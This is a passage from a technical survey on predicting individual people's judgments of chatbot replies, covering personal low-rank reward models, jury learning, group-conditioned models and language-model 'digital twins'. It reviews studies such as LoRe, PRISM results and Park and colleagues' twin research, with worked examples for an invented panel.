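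Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. Compared with the original annotators, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. On average, 14 per cent of their classifications differed from the standard classifier's, and the comments affected were more divisive than the rest. This is evidence that it matters whose judgments a system predicts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison did not include a jury-learning model with the original mix of annotators, so some of the changes may have come from switching models.

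### Low-rank personal reward models

Low-rank personal reward models are learned participant models of the kind described earlier, in which panelists share a few scores and differ in their weights. The shared scores are called basis rewards. If V(x, y) is the list of K basis rewards for reply y to request x, and w_i is panelist i's list of K weights, then her personal reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i V(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, V_k(x,y)$$

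The name comes from linear algebra. Under this formula, the enormous table of every panelist's reward for every possible reply is the product of two thinner tables, one with K weights per panelist and the other with K scores per reply, so its rank is at most K.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model, which converts each request and reply into 4,096 numbers. *LoRe* learns each person's weights together with a linear map from these numbers to the basis rewards. The probability that panelist i prefers A to B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own rewards in place of the pooled scores.

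This is nearly the model from virtual democracy, except that the features come from the data instead of a designer's list. It still assumes that a few shared scores can express what each panelist cares about. Bose and colleagues also require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so the model can't represent someone who dislikes what a basis rewards. Freedman drops this restriction.

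Learning the basis rewards requires knowing who gave each verdict. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model of this kind with one that learned its features from pooled verdicts and only afterwards fitted weights to each person. The model with pooled features did no better than one that ignored individuals. The raters were artificial, with likes and dislikes for properties such as the number of adverbs, but the result is plausible because features that divide people may cancel out in pooled data, leaving little signal from which a model could learn them.

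### Fitting a new panelist

Once the basis rewards exist, adding a panelist requires only K new numbers. Suppose K is 2. The first basis reward gives higher scores to replies that do what the user asked, and the second to replies that protect family ties. A new panelist compares three pairs of replies.

| Pair | A's lead on the first basis | A's lead on the second basis | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
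| 1 | +2 | −1 | B |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | B |
| 3 | +3 | −1 | A |

Let w be her weight on the first basis and 1 − w her weight on the second. A's lead over B in her reward is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, in pair 1, 3w − 2 in pair 2, and 4w − 1 in pair 3. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each lead into the probability that she prefers A, and the product of the probabilities of her three actual verdicts measures how well a given w fits. For the case of the ill mother, suppose that A leads by 2 on the first basis and trails by 2 on the second, so its overall lead is 4w − 2.

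| Weight on the first basis | Probability of her three verdicts | Predicted chance that she chooses A for the ill mother |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.218 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.031 | 88% |

The best fit is very close to 0.25, so the model predicts B. She seems to care more about family ties than about compliance, although in pair 3 a large gain in compliance outweighed them. Her three comparisons rule out a weight of 1 fairly well but don't narrow the weight much further. Weights of 0 and 0.5 make her verdicts about four fifths as probable as the best weight does, and they imply quite different predictions for the new case.

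One remedy is to combine a person's own fit with the average for the panel. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a classical statistical method called shrinkage to people's ratings of replies. The estimate for a person is

$$\hat\theta_i = \omega_i\,\theta_i^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_i)\,\theta^{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V_i is the sampling variance of person i's own fit. If V_i is three times τ² after three comparisons, ω_i is 0.25, and the estimate stays close to the average. Sampling variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so after 40 of them ω_i would be about 0.82.

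On the PRISM dataset's 0-to-100 ratings, using the same adjustment for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3. But Raj's method only shifts and stretches each person's scale, so it almost never changes which of two replies a person is predicted to prefer.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect by learning the starting value of the weights. In training, their method adjusts the weights slightly from a common starting value to fit a few of a person's verdicts, then tests them on that person's other verdicts. It then changes both the starting value and the basis rewards so that the adjusted weights predict those other verdicts better. People whose verdicts the model predicts badly count for more in training, because otherwise the method would settle on a starting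 value that suits the majority.

Collecting more verdicts from the same people has its limits if the model must also work for others. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in the wider population. With m raters who each give n verdicts, and leaving out constants, the main term of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

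Here σ²_within measures how much the model's error varies across one person's verdicts, and σ²_between measures how much the average error varies from person to person. Collecting more verdicts per person shrinks only the first term in the bracket. For a fixed total number of verdicts, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person, but one verdict per person is too little data to fit individual weights. An organiser who wants to predict the verdicts of the panel's own 200 members would therefore learn more from 40 verdicts from each member than from one verdict from each of 8,000 strangers.

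### Accuracy on real people's preferences

The best test of a personal reward model is whether it predicts someone's choices better than a pooled model does. Bose and colleagues ran this test on PRISM. They learned the basis rewards from 643 people and treated another 643 as newcomers. Their model predicted the newcomers' other choices with 71.0 per cent accuracy, using on average fewer than four comparisons from each newcomer. A pooled model reached 61.0 per cent, and two earlier personal methods reached 58.2 and 59.0 per cent.

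A gain of ten points from four comparisons is surprisingly large, given how little the three comparisons in the example settled. The gain must come from the personal weights or from a difference in how the researchers fitted the two models. If everyone had the same weights, the low-rank model would reduce to a single linear score, like the pooled model, so the gain can't come from a better general idea of what makes a good reply.

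Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They personalise a language model through its prompt. The model first guesses why a user made certain past choices, and the system keeps the explanations that help it predict the user's other choices. The system then writes a short description of the user, called a persona, from these explanations and puts it in the prompt with a few informative past choices.

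Ryan and colleagues tested this on a subset of PRISM filtered to be hard. They removed pairs that a user had rated almost equally and kept pairs on which AI judges disagreed. The results below are for the largest model they tried, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | Accuracy on the PRISM subset |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 54.4% |
| With the user's demographics | 53.9% |
| With a persona | 53.8% |
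| With selected past choices | 57.8% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned on PRISM | 63.5% |
| The same, with personas | 64.0% |

The prompted model did better when it was given a user's past choices, but not when it was given the written persona. A pooled reward model that had no information about the individual did considerably better than any prompted version, and adding personas to it changed the result by less than the margin of error. On these data, learning what PRISM users prefer in general was more useful than learning about one user from a handful of choices.

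Other recent figures for pooled models are very similar. Raj obtained 64.0 per cent on 278 people whose verdicts were not used in training, and *P-GenRM* (2026) gives 63.3 and 63.4 per cent for pooled models of two sizes. So the result of Bose and colleagues stands out mainly for its personal model. Their 71 per cent is not directly comparable with Ryan and colleagues' 64 per cent because of the filtering, and it would be unwise to count on a ten-point gain until other teams have reproduced it.

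PRISM is also a hard test because it has so few comparisons per person. Bose and colleagues ran another experiment, closer to the invented panel, with 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned the basis rewards from 20 of the workers and fitted weights for each of the other 20 from 50 comparisons. With 100 comparisons from each of the first 20, the personal model reached 66.2 per cent on the other 20 and the pooled model reached 60.0. With 150, the figures were 66.7 and 64.3, so the personal model's advantage shrank from about six points to about two as the pooled model received more data.

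Much higher figures usually come from artificial users. On the PersonalLLM dataset, Bose and colleagues report accuracies between 93 and 96 per cent for new users. Each of those users is a weighted combination of ten existing reward models, which is the structure a low-rank model assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the fitting method works when this assumption is true, but not whether it is true of people. Even so, artificial users remain common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), for example, evaluates its method on PersonalLLM and two other datasets with constructed preferences.

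### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

The jurors in Freedman's pipeline, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, are low-rank reward models, and the vote uses only their rankings of the replies. Multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its ranking, so a juror that chooses very consistently has no more influence than one that chooses less consistently. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −2, the first two jurors would outvote the third.

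Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choices, so near-identical replies do not split the vote.

The test on artificial annotators from three centuries used six moral concerns as the bases (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). An annotator's choices followed from the weight they gave each concern and from scores for how strongly each reply expressed it. The fitted models matched the true preferences on 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of new replies.

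But the fitting procedure already had the six dimensions that generated the choices and every reply's exact score on them, so it only had to recover the weights. With real people, a developer would also have to learn the dimensions and how to score replies on them, and PRISM suggests that this is much harder.

The experiment is more informative about voting. For each of three questions, Freedman drew 200 random juries of 30 jurors and compared four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so on only one of the three questions.

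On gender equality, instant runoff and plurality (which counts only first choices) most often selected the sixteenth-century jury's preferred reply from the mixed jury's rankings, while Borda count and the Copeland rule most often selected the twentieth-century jury's favourite. The sixteenth-century jurors' rankings were very similar, whereas the twentieth-century jurors' rankings had almost nothing in common. A cohesive minority can therefore do well under rules that depend on first choices, even when its members are simulated accurately.

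To keep up with changing values, Freedman proposes asking new participants a small selection of the original questions from time to time. The developer keeps the bases fixed, fits weights for the newcomers, adds the newcomers to the jury pool, and removes jurors who joined more than a set number of periods ago. If the population's values move by at most δ per period and jurors from the last T periods serve together, the older jurors' outdated values add at most (T − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Keeping five periods of jurors instead of one would add up to 2δ to that distance.

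This guarantee compares the jury with the closest approximation to people's values that the fixed bases allow, not with the values themselves. Suppose people come to worry about users growing emotionally dependent on chatbots, and none of the bases responds to this. Refitting the weights would then not capture the concern, the original questions might not cover it, and the bound would not include the resulting error. Freedman also suggests that a varied jury may be harder for a policy to exploit, but the experiments don't test that.

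### Group-conditioned models and the ecological fallacy

A group-conditioned reward model takes a person's recorded traits as input, such as age, gender or country, and makes the same prediction for everyone who shares them. In the notation above, it computes r(x, y, g), where g is the group. An individual model computes r(x, y, i), taking the person's identity or past verdicts as input. Jury learning combines the two approaches.

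Whether a reward model represents an individual or a group depends on the data, not the algorithm. Group preference optimization, for example, trains a neural network to predict a group's preferences from a few earlier ones. Ryan and colleagues applied it to single users, in effect treating each person as a group, and it scored between 55 and 56 per cent on their PRISM subset.

The ecological fallacy is inferring what one member of a group thinks from the group's average. Suppose 100 of the 200 panelists are older, and 60 of them would choose B in the case of the ill mother. Of the 100 younger panelists, 70 would choose A. A real vote gives A 110 votes and B 90. A group-conditioned model that gives each panelist the group's most likely verdict predicts B for all the older panelists and A for all the younger ones, so the vote is tied. The model is wrong about 70 people, and it makes the generations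 look completely opposed when a large minority of each agrees with the other's majority.

Keeping probabilities avoids the false tie. If the model gives every older panelist a 40 per cent chance of choosing A and every younger one a 70 per cent chance, the expected total is 110, as it should be. But the model doesn't identify which older panelists favour A, so reweighting by a trait it doesn't include, such as parenthood, may give the wrong result.

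Gordon and colleagues cite the ecological fallacy as a reason for modelling individuals and then sampling them into juries. Their interface also shows where each simulated juror falls within their group's range. They concede that a single verdict from the median jury can still hide disagreement within a group.

Whether demographics improve predictions may depend on what other information the model has. In the jury-learning experiment, the standard classifier had an error of 0.90 when predicting individual ratings. Adding group traits alone reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each person's identity as well reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from the identities.

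Raj tested whether six traits of PRISM participants (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English) were linked to how they used the rating scale. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variance. Ryan and colleagues found that adding demographics to the prompt helped two smaller language models, by 3.3 and 1.3 percentage points, but not the largest one.

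These studies suggest that demographics are a poor substitute for a person's own verdicts, but they do not establish whether demographics add anything once those verdicts are available. Gordon and colleagues report no model that includes personal identities but omits group traits, Raj tested traits as a replacement for personal data, and Ryan and colleagues supplied demographics without past choices. The missing experiment is to fit a model to the same people's verdicts twice, with and without their traits, and compare the predictions on new cases.

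The shrinkage formula suggests that demographics would have little effect for a panel with 40 verdicts per person. They could improve the starting point by replacing the panel's average with the average for the panelist's group. Suppose the average weight on the first basis is 0.5 for the whole panel and 0.4 for older panelists. After three comparisons, when ω is 0.25, switching to the group average lowers an older panelist's estimate by 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.075. After 40 comparisons, when ω is about 0.82, it lowers the estimate by 0.018.

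The effect could be larger on topics her verdicts didn't cover. Forty verdicts about medical and legal advice may not show how she would want a chatbot to discuss religion, and knowing she is devout might help.

The organiser needs demographic records to recruit a representative panel, weight each group properly, and check whether the model predicts some groups' verdicts less accurately than others'. None of these tasks requires the model to use a panelist's age or race when it predicts her verdict.

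## Language-model twins of particular panelists

A digital twin works from the text of a panelist's records, so it can use details that the few weights in a learned participant model would not capture, such as a remark that she hasn't spoken to her brother for ten years.

### What goes into the prompt

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built twins of US adults, and a 2026 revision used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. As in other twin studies, each prompt combines one person's records with new questions, in this case up to four.

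For the ill mother case, the question would include the daughter's request, replies A and B, and an instruction to predict which reply this panelist would choose. The designs differ only in their records, and the table shows what those records might contain for an invented panelist.

| What the twin is given | What the prompt would contain about her |
|---|---|
| Demographics | She is 61, female, white and politically moderate, and supports no party. |
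| A self-written profile | A paragraph written as if to a stranger: she is a retired nurse with two grown sons and is active in her church. |
| Past verdicts | Her 40 cases, each with the request, both replies and her choice. In one, she preferred a reply that drafted a resignation letter to one that asked whether the user was sure. |
| An interview transcript | About 12,000 words of questions and answers about her life, including the year she nursed her father after a long quarrel. |
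| Training on other people's answers | Any of the records above, but the developer has first fine-tuned the language model on other panelists' records and their verdicts on the same case. |

Different records can suggest different verdicts. The resignation letter points to A, because she let a user take a drastic step without questioning it, while the story about her father points to B. The design in the last row can't be used for the case of the ill mother, because nobody has judged that case.

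### How much each kind of record helps

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 people, roughly matched to the US adult population. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The script covers life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

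The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, which left 150. When they gave a twin survey answers, they withheld the answer it had to predict but included answers to related questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Self-written profile | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
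| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer matches people's responses about 20 points less often than people match their own responses when asked again. Giving a language model a person's demographics closes one point of that gap, giving it an interview closes ten, and giving it both an interview and survey answers closes between 13 and 14.

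A twin given only a person's demographics hardly models that individual. In a check on 200 participants, its answers matched the person's real answers 61 per cent of the time and those of a twin with no information about the person 75 per cent of the time. A twin given the person's interview and survey answers matched the real answers 73 per cent of the time and the no-information twin 64 per cent of the time.

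The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that the researchers trained on some participants' answers and tested on the remaining participants. Without the training, it scored 69.0 per cent when given the same records, so training added about six points. When it was trained with demographics alone, it scored 62.2 per cent. Other people's answers therefore helped mainly when the model also had detailed information about the person.

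Park and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier for each survey question, using people's demographics and their answers to the other questions. When trained on 841 people's answers to the target question, it scored 72.6 per cent, almost the same as the twin prompted with an interview and survey answers, which was given nobody else's answer to that question. When trained on only 25 people's answers, the classifier scored 57.6 per cent, which is worse than always guessing the most common answer. The best argument for using twins in the case of the ill mother is that they don't need other people's answers, since the developer has no verdicts to train on.

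Interviews may be less useful for a panel on AI behaviour than these results suggest, because verdicts on chatbot replies are more like attitudes than facts, and interviews reveal less about attitudes. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that the average interview stated the answer to 10.5 per cent of the survey questions and stated or implied it for 41.4 per cent. It put the second figure at 70 per cent for factual questions but only 24 per cent for social and moral attitudes. Twins built from interviews did better than twins built from survey answers on questions about work and background, but worse on attitudes.

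Past answers help more when they are close to the new question. In an exploratory test for the 2024 version, the researchers withheld every answer in the same category as the question, and twins built from the remaining answers were 76 per cent as accurate as people's own retest answers. In the 2026 version, they withheld only the questions being asked, and twins using the same older language model, GPT-4o, reached 82 per cent. The two tests used different numbers of people and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

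The most quoted figure from this work, 85 per cent, is also a ratio of this kind. In the 2024 version, twins built from interviews gave the right answer 68.85 per cent of the time and participants repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of about 0.85. The ratio also makes weak methods look good. In the 2026 data, always guessing the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or about 75 per cent. The 2026 version reports plain accuracy first. As a ratio, its twins would score 88 per cent when built from interviews and 92 per cent when built from interviews and survey answers.

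Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and ran the first analysis before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Where richer records did not help

In the economic games, participants decided, for example, how to split a sum between themselves and a fund that would be doubled and shared. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave a typical error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins given demographics had an error of 0.27, those given interviews 0.28, and those given interviews and survey answers 0.29. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement.

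The likely reason is that the records contain little relevant information. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The twins stayed close to the language model's default. Real participants put 74 per cent of their money into the shared fund on average, while the twins with the fullest records put in 56 per cent and a twin with no personal information put in 50. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting nearly the same choice for everybody.

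Park and colleagues also compared the twins with the participants as a group, using eight measures of statistical distortion. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt removed a median of 53.5 per cent of the distortion found with demographics alone, and the fine-tuned model removed 69 per cent. The prompted twins had less distortion on seven of the eight measures, but some remained on every measure. The measure that did not improve was a tendency to choose more selfishly or more profitably than people do in the games.

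One of the eight measures, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology, matters particularly for panels. It was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among twins with the fullest records. An organiser who used such twins to look for factions in a panel would find sharper political divisions than the real panel has. The twins also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, with a median effect 8.2 times its real size for demographic twins and 4.9 times for twins with the fullest records. Simulations could therefore lead an organiser to overestimate how much a change in a reply's wording would affect the panel.

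### More answers, and how to present them

*Synthetic Personalities* compares ways of building twins from existing records. It builds twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, and tests them on 183 withheld questions. The comparison varies how much information three open-weight language models receive, whether it is given as raw questions and answers or as a written summary, and whether the models are told to reason first.

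The smallest amount was 38 demographic facts, compared with the five that Park and colleagues used. The researchers then added 728 other answers in four equal batches, starting with the questions on which people differed most. The table averages the results over all three models and all four ways of prompting them. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages above. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce which people gave higher or lower answers to each question.

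| Answers added to the demographics | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 0.29 |
| 182 | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| 364 | 71.2% | 0.42 |
| 546 | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 728 | 73.9% | 0.51 |

The last 182 answers added one point of accuracy and almost nothing to the correlation, so returns diminish. But the first 182 added no accuracy, so a short record of a panelist's answers may not make a twin more accurate. The order of the answers does not explain this, because adding them at random gave statistically indistinguishable results in a test with one model.

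More information about the person helped most on questions where a typical answer was often wrong. In one configuration, the researchers divided the questions into thirds by how well the language model did with no such information. Going from demographics to the full record added 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 on the easiest.

With the full record, raw answers gave higher accuracy than summaries for every model, with and without reasoning, by 0.3 to 9.8 points. Summaries lose detail; for example, one participant chose the lowest of six levels of agreement with a statement about getting annoyed when other people take her attention away, and the summary said only that she does not react with annoyance. Raw answers took up nearly three times as much of the prompt as summaries.

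This advantage did not extend to the correlation. When the twins had only 182 answers beyond demographics, the summaries produced the higher correlation in all six comparisons. A summary may help a language model identify what is distinctive about someone when the person's record is short, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

Reasoning before answering changed each model's average accuracy by less than two points. It raised the correlation by 0.07 for one model and 0.04 for another but did not help the third, and it made predictions 3 to 21 times slower. Park and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning did not change accuracy.

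Only about seven of the 183 test questions concern attitudes, values or personality. Most cover topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one fact about a person often implies another. The study is therefore better evidence about how to present a record than about how well a twin would predict moral judgments.

### Augmented democracy in Brazil

Choices between policy proposals are closer to a panel's verdicts. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses 8,719 such choices, about 33 from each of 267 volunteers, made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came mainly from the programmes of the two leading candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The paper's long-term idea is that each citizen would train a software agent to vote on individual policies, instead of choosing a party's whole set of policies.

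They fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. Each training prompt described a volunteer by age, sex, education, location and political orientation, presented two proposals, and gave the volunteer's choice. They included every pair in both orders because language models often choose whichever option comes first. Even so, four of the six trained models gave the same answer in both orders less than about 70 per cent of the time.

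In the individual test, the models predicted the choices of the other half of the volunteers. The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the next three about 70 per cent. The models also usually did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The bundle rule could not make a prediction when both proposals came from the same candidate, but the models were still right 65 to 77 per cent of the time in those cases.

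These models are group-conditioned rather than twins in the strict sense, because they had no data on the choices of the people they were predicting. Gudiño and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of always picking the proposal that was more popular in the training half. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the models' accuracy came from information about the voter.

The aggregate test measured how well a small sample reproduces each proposal's popularity among all 267 people, where popularity is the share of its comparisons that a proposal wins. The choices of about 13 people, 5 per cent of the volunteers, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in popularity. The researchers then trained a model on those 13 people and added its predictions for about 50 others, which raised the figure to around 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions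 raised the figure by 7 to 10 points.

A model that is wrong about a quarter of individual choices can still help this much because the small sample is noisy. Thirteen people make about 430 choices, so each proposal appears only about 13 times, and a few unusual choices can change its position. The language model reduces this noise, partly by drawing on what it learned about Brazilian politics before the study. But the test measures correlation, so it would not detect predictions that made every proposal's support look closer to 50 per cent than it is. The test supports using the method to rank proposals, but not to estimate how many people favour each one.

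In a further test, Gudiño and colleagues gave the language model each person's demographics and some of their choices, then had it predict others. The aggregate gain was larger, as one would expect, but they do not report how accurately this version predicted individual choices.

### A panel with 40 verdicts per person

The invented panel has no interviews and only 40 verdicts from each member, so its twins will probably be less accurate than those of Park and colleagues, which drew on more than 200 other answers. The German results suggest that a short record may add little accuracy. Park and colleagues also cite a comparison of twins with people across 19 new studies, in which twins based on full survey records did barely better than twins based on demographics. But all 40 verdicts concern chatbot replies, so they are probably closer to the new case than most survey questions are to each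 other.

Panelists' records also differ in how close they are to the new question. The 27 people who judged the first version of the mother case have already answered nearly the same question, so their twins only have to predict whether the illness would change their minds. The twins of the other 173 have to infer a view on family estrangement from cases about other subjects, and their predictions will probably be worse.

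The prompt should include each of the panelist's verdicts with both replies and any reasons she gave, because a list of A's and B's would mean nothing without the replies. The developer could also try adding a summary of her apparent priorities, though the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Short summaries tracked differences between people better than raw answers did in the German study, but in the earlier tests on PRISM, selected past choices helped the largest model and personas did not.

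Fine-tuning is feasible, since the panel's 8,000 verdicts are nearly as many as the Brazilian study had. But in both studies, the gains from training came on questions or proposals that the training data covered. For the case of the ill mother, a model could learn from other panelists only how verdicts on earlier cases correlate. Park and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data. A developer should therefore judge such a model only on cases entirely absent from training.

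If the organiser can still contact the panel, a short interview might help more than further training. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, which suggests that about 25 minutes could be enough. Because life stories revealed so little about moral attitudes, the interview should probably cover advice, autonomy and what people want from a chatbot, although none of these studies tested an interview of that kind.

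Before relying on any of these designs, the developer should run the same prompts without the panelists' records and compare both sets of predictions with real verdicts. If the records don't improve accuracy, the 200 twins are effectively 200 samples from the same language model.

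## Testing simulated panelists on new cases and new people

What a comparison with real verdicts can show depends on which verdicts the developer keeps back. There are three main tests.

| Test | What the model has before it predicts | What a good result would show for the invented panel |
|---|---|---|
| Known people, new cases | The panelist's verdicts on other cases, but nobody's on this one | Models of the 200 panelists can label cases the panel never saw |
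| New people, known cases | Other people's verdicts on this case, and some records of the newcomer | A model can tell how a new recruit would have judged the original 300 cases |
| New people, new cases | Other people's verdicts on other cases, and some records of the newcomer | The method also works for people outside the panel |

To label 200,000 new cases on behalf of the same 200 people, the developer needs good test results for known people on new cases. Good results for new people on known cases aren't enough, because other people's verdicts on a case reveal how people in general judge it, and a new case like the ill mother's has no verdicts. Some of the best figures so far come from tests with new people on known cases, including the 75.2 per cent for fine-tuned twins and the 76.7 per cent for the Brazilian voting models. Testing new people on new cases matters if the organiser wants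 to replace members or claims that the labels represent a wider public.

The PRISM experiments hold out both people and cases from training. Like Bose and colleagues, Cai and colleagues trained a model on half of the users and adapted it to the other half. Only one person judged each PRISM prompt, so the second half's cases were also new to the model.

### How answers leak into a test

The developer should treat all variants of a request as one family and hold back the whole family for testing. Suppose the panel had judged both versions of the mother case, and the developer held back the version with the ill mother but trained on the other. For anyone who judged both, the model could repeat that person's verdict on the other version. The test score would then overstate how well the model predicts verdicts on most of the 200,000 cases, which have no near-copy in the panel's record. Splitting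 the 8,000 verdicts at random would be worse, because other panelists' verdicts on every test case would stay in the training data.

Language models can also reproduce answers from published surveys and experiments in their training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a probable example. Its digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one.

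Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller than it sounds. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested whether 37 language models could recite items from a Lithuanian workplace survey. No model recalled more than 4.7 per cent of them word for word, and recall was unrelated to how realistic a model's simulated answers were. But a model can predict how people usually answer a question without being able to recite it. Predicting the usual answer raises raw accuracy but reveals nothing about a particular respondent. Using a panel's own unpublished cases avoids the problem, at least until the organiser releases them.

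*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that works even if the model has memorised some cases. The researcher defines the full pool of cases in advance, draws the validation cases from it at random, and keeps them out of any tuning. Memorised cases then appear in the test about as often as in the pool, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for that pool, though not for any other.

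### How much of a verdict is predictable

Panelists sometimes give a different verdict when asked the same question again, which limits how closely any model can match their verdicts. Measuring this limit, called the retest ceiling, requires asking the same people the same questions again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six dilemmas, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features. In the larger study, which recruited 82 people, participants made their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time in three dilemmas on which nearly everybody agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time in three controversial ones.

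If someone picks one of two patients 86 per cent of the time, her answers on two occasions will match about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model that always predicted her usual choice would be right 86 per cent of the time. Agreement between two sittings therefore understates the best accuracy a model could reach, and a score slightly above it isn't necessarily evidence of cheating.

Verdicts on chatbot replies may be less stable than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, and they preferred the same reply in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. If people were equally consistent on every pair and never called one a tie, they would be making their usual choice 80 per cent of the time, and no model could predict their choices more accurately than that. The 80 per cent is a rough estimate, because ten people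 is a small sample and they could in fact answer "about the same". But if the limit is near 80 per cent, the 64 per cent that pooled reward models reach on PRISM looks less poor.

### Scoring well without knowing anybody

The case-average baseline predicts each panelist's verdict from the average verdict of the others on the same case. If the prediction has to be A or B, it is whichever most of them chose. In the table below, five invented panelists judge four cases. Each cell gives the panelist's verdict followed by a personal model's prediction, with the model's errors in bold.

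| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | A, A | B, **A** | A, A | B, B |
| Panelist 2 | A, A | B, B | A, A | A, A |
| Panelist 3 | A, A | B, B | B, B | B, **A** |
| Panelist 4 | A, **B** | A, A | A, A | B, B |
| Panelist 5 | B, B | B, B | A, **B** | B, B |
| Baseline, for everybody | A | B | A | B |

Raw accuracy doesn't distinguish the baseline from the personal model, since both are right 16 times out of 20. The baseline treats all five people as identical. The personal model finds the lone dissenter in every case, but it also wrongly predicts a second one each time.

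Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use a score that can. Let v_ic be panelist i's verdict on case c, with 1 for A and 0 for B, and let v̄_c be the average verdict on that case. They subtract this average from both the verdict and the prediction, then square the correlation between the results over all pairs of panelists and cases:

$$d_{ic} = v_{ic} - \bar v_c, \qquad \hat d_{ic} = \hat v_{ic} - \bar v_c, \qquad R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \mathrm{Corr}^2\left(d, \hat d\right)$$

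The baseline's correlation is zero because the real departures within each case add up to zero and the baseline predicts the same value for everyone in the case. The personal model's correlation is 0.57, which gives a de-meaned R² of 0.32. The score measures only whether the pattern of departures is right, so a model could get a perfect score while predicting every departure at half its true size.

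The developer can't use the case average to label the case of the ill mother, because computing it requires real verdicts on that case. So a simulated panel may be useful even if it is less accurate than the average. But unless it is more accurate, its raw accuracy is no evidence that it models individuals.

### Nineteen studies of people and their twins

Peng and colleagues carried out the largest direct comparison. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of roughly 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. Each person also had a "twin", a language model (GPT-4.1) given all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The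 twins answered the same questions as the people.

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation is computed across people for each outcome and then averaged across outcomes, so it measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers.

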